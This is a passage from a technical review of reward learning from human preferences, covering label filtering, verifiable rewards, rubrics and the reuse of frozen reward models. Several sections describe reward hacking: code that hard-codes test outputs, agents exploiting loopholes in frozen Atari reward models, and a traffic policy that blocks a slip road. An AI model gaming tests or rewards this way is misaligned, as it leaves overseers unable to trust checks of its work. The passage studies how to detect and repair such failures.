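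The second stage used no new human judgments. The program compared the existing label on each remaining pair with the prediction of a reward model trained only on human-verified data. It kept the pair if the two agreed and if either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage also agreed.

Filtering preference pairs for quality helped much more than adding more pairs. In an experiment on an earlier set of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model. But about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

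One test compared ways of filtering over a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

The human advantage depended heavily on how people worked:

| What the human judges had | Gain over the starting model |
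|---|---|
| the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| also search engines, language models and other tools | 3.2 points |

The first gain is smaller than the difference between data samples in this test, which was up to 0.6 points. So unaided people weren't clearly better than language models here, and the best "human" labels were made partly with AI help.

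Liu and colleagues conclude that fully automatic filtering was unsatisfactory, but they couldn't afford to try it with the strongest reasoning models of the time, so newer judges may do better. Their benchmarks also include many questions of fact and correctness, where a search engine helps more than with questions of taste.

### Rewards that need no preference

For some tasks, a program can check the result. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) typically gives a reward of 1 if a maths answer matches the known solution or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't require people to compare answers or a reward model to be trained.

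This removes the need for comparisons for maths problems with known answers, code with good tests, instructions about format, and games with a reliable score. It doesn't cover the quality of an essay, the tone of medical advice or the style of a backflip. Many tasks are only partly covered. Tests can show that code works, for example, but not that other programmers will find it easy to read.

A robot can likewise get a reward for reaching a goal that a sensor can detect, such as an open door. Yu and colleagues point out that such rewards are too rare for the agent to learn efficiently, and that designers often reward progress toward the goal instead. Credit assignment and exploration therefore remain difficult even when no human labels are needed. Similarly, a language model that never produces a correct answer learns nothing from having its answers checked.

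Checks can be incomplete too. A program that hard-codes the expected outputs for the tested inputs can pass its tests without solving the problem, much as the robot vacuum cleaner gets its reward for covering up dirt.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that rubrics extend the approach to tasks with no single right answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward can be the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a rubric for a maths tutor gives 3 points for correct maths, 2 for not giving the answer away and 1 for asking about the student's reasoning. A reply that is correct and asks about the student's reasoning, but gives the answer away, gets 4 points out of 6, for a reward of 0.67.

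An expert can write a rubric once instead of judging thousands of pairs, and a model then judges whether each answer meets the criteria. This is still AI feedback, but each judgment is narrower. The model can judge a criterion wrongly, and anything the rubric omits earns no reward.

### Whether the demand has only moved

Most of these substitutes depend on earlier human work. A language model used to judge answers was trained on human writing, and usually on human comparisons as well. People also wrote the rewards for the ten tasks in Hejna and Sadigh's pre-training. On this view, these methods still need as much human data, but other people have already supplied it.

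The Skywork results support this objection, since language models contributed little until they had human-labelled examples to follow. Shared errors make the dependence riskier, because a majority vote helps only when the judges make different mistakes. If a model is right 84% of the time and always repeats its mistakes, a majority vote over five of its answers is also right 84% of the time. The repeated mistake then appears in every label of that kind, and training pushes the policy towards it. Liu and colleagues combined several language models to reduce this risk, but models trained on similar text can still share errors.

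There is also evidence against the objection. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model improved from its own labels without further human comparisons, presumably because it could recognise better answers than it usually wrote. Human labels share errors too, especially when a few people supply most of them, as in Anthropic's early data. Models can also find mistakes in existing labels. Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs that their filters had rejected and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Checking a maths answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

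Much of the information still comes from people, but reusing a judging model reduces the need for new human labels. One such model can label any number of new tasks, while comparisons of Hopper's backflips are of little use for other tasks. New human labels are hardest to replace when earlier data are a poor guide, as with a new kind of behaviour or the preferences of a minority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict labelling rules may miss minority preferences.

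A developer can detect most failures of these methods with a small sample of new human judgements:

| Method | What it needs | Label saving reported | How to notice failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels and cropping (SURF) | unjudged behaviour and a fairly accurate reward model | about 6 times fewer on one task, but no clear gain over PEBBLE in later tests | people reject clearly more than 1% of the pseudo-labels that passed a 99% threshold |
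| Pre-training on other tasks | comparisons or known rewards from similar tasks | about 20 times fewer on the new task | a reward model trained from scratch on the same answers does better |
| Pre-training on bad behaviour | behaviour with almost nothing good in it | better results from the same number in 23 of 36 tests | steps that people like keep their low scores |
| Weighting by a demonstration (SPW) | one expert run | 62% success with 100 labels, against 42% with 200 and no demonstration | good clips that differ from the demonstration score badly |
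| AI feedback | a capable judging model | all human comparisons, with similar results on three language tasks | agreement with new human labels is low, or falls during training |
| Curation by people and models | a large pool of pairs and careful human labels for some of them | no human judgements in the second stage, which covered most of the 40 million pairs | more filtered data doesn't improve accuracy on new human labels |
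| Verifiable rewards | a reliable test of the result | all comparisons | people find bad answers that pass the test |
| Rubrics | written criteria and a judging model | all comparisons, but experts must write the criteria | rubric scores rise while people's ratings don't |

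## Training a new agent on an old reward model

A developer can avoid collecting new labels by freezing a reward model that somebody has already trained and training a new agent on its scores. The developer may have a better reinforcement learning algorithm than the original one, or may want a larger policy network. The robot may also have changed. A heavier Hopper, for example, would need a new policy for the same backflip. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language model developers can also use a publicly available reward model instead of fitting one.

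The agent that trained alongside the reward model (the sampler) may perform well even when a new agent trained on that reward model (the relearner) does not. McKinney and colleagues argue that in that case the method has learned a policy, with the reward model as a training aid, and hasn't really learned a reward function. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward model, but it may not matter to a developer who needs one policy for one unchanging task and can discard the reward model afterwards.

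### The retraining test

A developer can find out whether a reward model is reusable by reusing it under controlled conditions:

1. Freeze the reward model, including any constants that rescale its scores.
2. Train several new agents on it from different random starting weights. Keep the sampler's algorithm and settings at first, so that a change of algorithm can't explain the result.
3. Measure each agent's true return. In a simulator, a program can calculate this from the known reward. Elsewhere, people can compare clips of the new agent with clips of the sampler.
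4. Compare the result with the sampler's and, if possible, with that of an agent trained on the true reward.
5. Continue training well beyond the sampler's number of steps, and plot the learned return and the true return together.

It takes few human judgements to detect a bad failure. For example, if the two agents were equally good, people would prefer the sampler in at least 18 of 20 pairs only 0.02% of the time.

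To test a reward-learning method rather than a single reward model, the developer has to repeat the whole process, including training the reward model. Five new agents trained on the same reward model share its errors, so the developer can learn little from them about how the next reward model will turn out.

### More training for the sampler, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses some for using large forces. A program generated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread evenly over 50 rounds.

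The researchers varied how long the sampler trained, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Between rounds of comparisons, the sampler trained for 20,000 steps when the total was 1 million and 160,000 when it was 8 million. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward model, giving 50 relearners per setting.

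More training between rounds raised the sampler's return but lowered the relearners' return. A developer who looked only at the sampler's return would therefore have chosen the setting that produced the worst reward models for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues examined the comparisons to find the reason. In an example run with 8 million steps, almost all the segments came from behaviour with a high true reward. In one with 1 million steps, the segments covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. The schedule would lead one to expect this. After five rounds, the program has supplied only 200 comparisons, but the sampler with the larger budget has already trained for 800,000 steps. If it performs well by then, most of the other 1,800 comparisons are between two segments of good behaviour.

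A new agent starts by moving at random, so it needs a reward model that can tell a bad attempt from a slightly less bad one. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance about the attempts that come before it. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment changed the data only indirectly, by changing the sampler's training. A more direct test would keep the sampler's training fixed and replace some of the late comparisons with early ones.

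If the hypothesis is right, the comparisons that help the sampler most may not suit a relearner. For example, QPA collects comparisons only of the sampler's latest behaviour, but a new agent has to pass through many other states before it reaches that behaviour.

The effect did not appear in a smaller task, a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner of the bottom row. Training the sampler for longer didn't significantly harm the relearners, and they did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues suggest that small tasks leave little room for a gradual decline, because the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, so a relearner matches it, or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

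They also used EPIC to measure how far the learned rewards were from the true one. EPIC is a distance that ignores differences in scale and certain other changes that don't affect the best policy. This distance began to grow after 400,000 steps, but the relearners did no worse, so a reward function can become less accurate without becoming worse for retraining.

### High scores in places nobody judged

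Another experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers ran it with 20 random seeds and 2,500 simulated comparisons per run. They calculated each relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so poor exploration by the relearner can't explain a failure.

When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When it was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with either reward model, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

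McKinney and colleagues explain that the samplers mostly stayed inside, so the data contained few comparisons from the outside room. A neural network still gives every outside square a score, and some of these scores are high for no good reason, which the researchers call *reward delusions*. If a delusion is higher than any reward inside, the best policy for the learned reward is to go to that square.

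Suppose the best state that people have judged has a reward of 1, and 100 unjudged states have a true reward of 0. The reward model's errors on the unjudged states are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model is right about these states on average, but an agent that maximises reward looks for the highest score. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among the unjudged states is expected to be about 1.25, which is more than the reward of the best judged state.

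Averaging five models with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, to 0.22, and lowers the expected highest score to about 0.56. The table adds two less favourable cases.

| Reward model | Unjudged states | Standard deviation of the error | Expected highest score | Chance that a worthless state scores above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 90% |
| Average of five, independent errors | 100 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.04% |
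| Average of five, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 100 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 39% |
| Average of five, independent errors | 1 million | 0.22 | 1.09 | 98% |

In the third row, the five networks tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging removes less of the error. This could happen in practice, since the reward networks in Driss and colleagues' ensemble soon looked very similar. The last row shows how a remedy that works in a small grid could fail in a larger task. The calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a network usually makes similar errors on neighbouring states, so a million states contain far fewer than a million independent errors.

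RUNE adds the disagreement among the reward model's networks to the reward as a bonus. This makes sense during reward learning, because somebody will soon judge the uncertain behaviour. Once the reward model is frozen, nobody will judge it, so a cautious developer would subtract the disagreement instead, to make the new agent avoid states on which the networks differ.

McKinney and colleagues warn that their true rewards and environments were simple. Similar failures occur in harder tasks, but they may have a different cause there, and training the sampler less or using an ensemble might not help. They tested the ensemble only in the grid, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the failures in HalfCheetah.

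### Earlier signs

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported a related problem in Pong, where the agent played endless rallies. The reward model had data only on the agent's early behaviour and failed once the agent improved. This is closer to the reverse of the HalfCheetah case, where the reward models had data mostly on late behaviour and didn't work for agents that were just starting. The Pong result also involved only one agent, so it wasn't a retraining test.

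The first real retraining test in this line of work takes up half a page of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The researchers took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier than one that is still changing. It did much worse in three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), which the researchers had added because they are hard to explore.

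In those games, the new agents learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model, so their return under the reward model kept rising while the game score collapsed. This problem differs from a lack of guidance at the start of training. The last step of the test extends training because a developer who stopped early might have seen a good agent.

The same loopholes did less damage when people, or a program in their place, kept labelling new clips. Once an exploit became common in the agent's behaviour, it appeared in the clips, and the new labels lowered its score. The original agents sometimes got worse for a while as their return under the learned reward rose, particularly when the labels were noisy, but they recovered. The researchers found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. The sampler's good performance therefore depends partly on corrections that a relearner never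 gets.

A stronger new agent could make matters worse. In 2022 work cited by McKinney and colleagues, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave agents flawed hand-written rewards. Larger policy networks sometimes earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. If the same holds for learned rewards, using a better algorithm or a larger network, two of the main reasons for reusing a reward model, also increases the risk.

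### A hand-written reward with learned corrections

A more encouraging result comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), doesn't learn a reward from nothing. A person writes an imperfect reward function, and comparisons are used only to correct it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

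where g is a neural network that gives a correction for each step. In one task, a program controls some of the cars on a motorway and the hand-written reward is the average speed. The best policy for this reward is to block the slip road so that no other cars can join. The correction has to lower the score for blocking.

In each round, a simulated judge compares whole trajectories of the latest policy with those of a fixed *reference policy*, for instance one that imitates a few human drivers. With G(A) for the sum of the corrections over trajectory A, leaving out discounting, the program minimises

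usual preference loss
+ λ₁ · average of [ G(A)² + G(B)² ] over pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly
+ λ₂ · average of G(preferred trajectory)² over pairs that it ranks wrongly

The first penalty discourages changes where the hand-written reward already agrees with the judge. The second favors lowering the score of the bad trajectory over raising the score of the good one. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 8 to a run that blocks the slip road and 5 to the reference run, and the judge prefers the reference run. Raising the reference run by 4 would add 16λ₂ to the loss, while lowering the blocking run by 4 would add no penalty. Both penalties shrink over the rounds, so the comparisons can eventually override a hand-written reward that is wrong in other ways.

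Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards, using different random seeds, to see whether these rewards were as fragile as those of McKinney and colleagues. The new agents became near-optimal in all three tasks: controlling traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. When they trained for longer than the original agents, their performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

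Repaired rewards might be easier to reuse for two reasons. First, the hand-written part gives reasonable guidance in many states that the comparisons never covered, and the penalties keep the learned part small. Second, the reference policy adds another kind of behaviour to every round, so the data can't narrow entirely to what the latest policy does. However, the retest didn't include rewards learned from scratch, so it doesn't show how much either feature helped. It also used three seeds and simulated labels. The method needs a hand-written reward that contains some information about the task. In a grid task, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward function.

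Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new agent for about as many steps as the agents used in the repair, because the judge had seen only what agents could discover in that many steps. This advice limits what reuse can achieve, since a better algorithm may discover as much in the same number of steps as the old one would have in many more.

Mixing the learned reward with another reward is a further safeguard. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a navigation experiment that freezes each reward model before training a policy. The policy's reward is the environment's reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned one. This is an easier test of the reward model than training on the learned reward alone, because the environment still rewards reaching the goal when the learned reward is wrong.

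### Is it an inability?

McKinney and colleagues conclude only that current methods *may* produce rewards that aren't reliable for retraining. Ji and colleagues overstate this when they cite them for "the inability to use the learned preference model for retraining". In the two-room grid, many relearners beat their samplers even with a single network, and with five networks none did worse than its sampler. Most of the frozen Atari rewards didn't lead to a collapse, and the repaired rewards trained near-optimal agents.

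A learned reward can be fundamentally wrong and still work. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a grid in which the agent earns 1 for covering a goal square. They fitted a network to the true rewards of an expert's steps, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. By editing the images by hand, they found that the network had learned to give 0 if a goal is visible anywhere and 1 if none is. This rule agrees with the true one as long as there is only one goal, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

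The researchers then moved the network to a grid with two goals. Covering one goal left the other visible, so the network gave about 0 for success and slightly negative scores otherwise. These numbers were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored highest, and new agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network would fail if the grid contained an object that removed the goals. The agent would go to that object and collect a high learned reward because no goals were visible, but its true return would be 0.

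"Unreliability" is therefore a better word than "inability". To find out whether a particular reward model will work again, a developer has to run the retraining test, and repeat it after changing the task. The developer can't tell from the sampler's performance, and looking at the reward function's outputs isn't enough either, because a wrong function sometimes trains a good agent.

### Renewing the reward model as a language model changes

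Ordinary language-model training already includes a mild form of relearning. In InstructGPT's third step, a policy trains on a fixed reward model. The policy starts from a model that already writes sensible answers, much like those that people compared, while a robot's relearner starts from random behaviour. A penalty for drift then keeps the policy close to those answers. The reward model therefore has relevant data at the start of training, which the HalfCheetah reward models may have lacked.

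An old reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves. If the early comparisons mostly set correct answers against incorrect ones, the reward model learns to recognise mistakes. Once nearly every answer is correct, the remaining differences are in clarity, tone and detail, which those comparisons barely covered. The model may then rank the new answers by accidental features, such as length, and further training of the policy makes those features more common.

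This fits the reward model's weakness at comparing two good answers, which led Anthropic to collect new comparisons about once a week. Meta also collected new comparisons as Llama 2 changed. New comparisons protected the original Atari agents in the same way, but they came in smaller and more frequent batches.

The HalfCheetah result is a reason to add the new comparisons to the old ones instead of replacing them. A reward model fitted only to the latest answers might rank two good answers very well but score bad ones unreliably. This wouldn't harm the current policy, which rarely produces bad answers, but it would harm a different model that starts out producing worse ones.

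The drift penalty also gives less protection when the agent is a new generation of model. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, which is now the new model. If people never compared answers in the new model's style, the policy can stay close to its starting point and still be far from the reward model's data. Developers then have to check how well the old comparisons cover the new model's answers.

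### Reward models and policies from the same family

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one right answer out of four, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In the sixth, questions have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model has to score all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any one right answer. Of more than 100 reward models evaluated, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored highest, at 84.1%.

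They also used reward models for training with PPO, and found that a reward model's high score wasn't enough. The trained policy can be significantly worse if the reward model and the policy don't come from the same *lineage*, or line of models. A developer who downloads the highest-scoring reward model may therefore do worse than one who picks a lower-scoring one from the policy's lineage.

This makes it awkward to reuse a reward model across generations, because switching to a policy from a new model line breaks the match. A better new base model is one of the main reasons to train again.

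Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between benchmark scores and the results of *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They describe the benchmark as only a helpful signal for PPO. Best-of-N is probably a safer way to reuse an old reward model than PPO, because the language model doesn't change and the reward model only has to rank answers that the language model would have written anyway. But a very large N gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer that it scores too highly.

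*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

### Accurate scores that teach too slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor choice for a new policy. Razin and colleagues trace this to the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores vary among the answers that a policy is likely to write:

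Var = average over the policy's answers of ( r(x, y) − average score )²

Each training update depends on how far the answers' scores are from the policy's average score. If all the likely answers score almost the same, the objective is nearly flat and training is slow.

Suppose an old policy is equally likely to write a good answer, which the reward model scores 0.6, or a bad one, which it scores −0.6. The scores average 0, with a variance of 0.36. A newer policy chooses equally often between two good answers, which the same reward model scores 0.60 and 0.62.

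| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two likely answers | −0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 and 0.62 |
| Distance of each from the average | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Reward variance | 0.36 | 0.0001 |
| Accuracy, if the second answer is better | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

Var^(−1/3)

where Var is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. In the example, the variance is 3,600 times smaller for the new policy. The cube root of 3,600 is about 15, so the minimum training time is about 15 times as long, other things being equal. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the learned one.

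Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, so it can't reveal when the scores are too close together for a policy to learn quickly. Razin and colleagues construct cases in which a perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model works in this extreme case because it clearly separates the answers that matter for the policy. They also prove that different reward models can be best for different starting policies, since the same model may give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's.

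The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and some also assume that each possible answer has its own adjustable probability. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the main conclusions. In some experiments, training on a learned reward with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

Multiplying the old reward model's scores doesn't solve the problem for a new policy, because it also multiplies the model's errors. In the example, multiplying by 60 would restore the original distances from the average. But if the errors on these answers are around 0.02, they grow to 1.2, as large as the gap between the two scores. The new policy would then learn quickly from scores that may be in the wrong order. It needs a reward model fitted to comparisons between good answers.

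### Telling the failures apart

When a new agent performs poorly, it is often unclear whether the learned reward is wrong or the reinforcement learning algorithm has failed to optimise it, as Michaud and colleagues note. Scoring the sampler's stored behaviour with the frozen reward model helps to distinguish these two causes.

| New agent's learned return | New agent's true return | Likely fault |
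|---|---|---|
| higher than the sampler's | lower than the sampler's | the reward model overrates behaviour that nobody judged |
| lower than the sampler's | lower than the sampler's | the agent hasn't found behaviour that the reward model itself scores highly |
| keeps rising | rises, then falls | training has gone beyond the behaviour that the comparisons covered |
| barely changes, with similar scores for all its behaviour | barely changes | the reward variance is too low for this policy |

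In the first and third cases, the developer needs comparisons of the new agent's behaviour, or has to stop training earlier. In the second, more exploration or a better starting policy may be enough, though the reward model may also give poor guidance before the agent reaches the good behaviour. A quick check is to start the new agent from the sampler's weights. If it keeps the good behaviour, the reward model can give high reward to that behaviour but can't guide an agent that hasn't learned it. In the last case, the developer needs comparisons between answers of similar quality.

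For language models, the old comparisons may be worth keeping even if the old reward model isn't. A developer can fit a new reward model to them, starting from a model related to the new policy, so that the reward model and policy again share an origin without any new labels. To test reuse across generations, the developer could train the same new policy on three reward models: the old one, a new network fitted to the old comparisons, and a new network fitted to an equal number of fresh comparisons of the new model's answers. People would then compare the three resulting policies. Any improvement from the first to the second would show the harm from reusing the old network, and any improvement from the second to the third would show the harm from reusing the old data.
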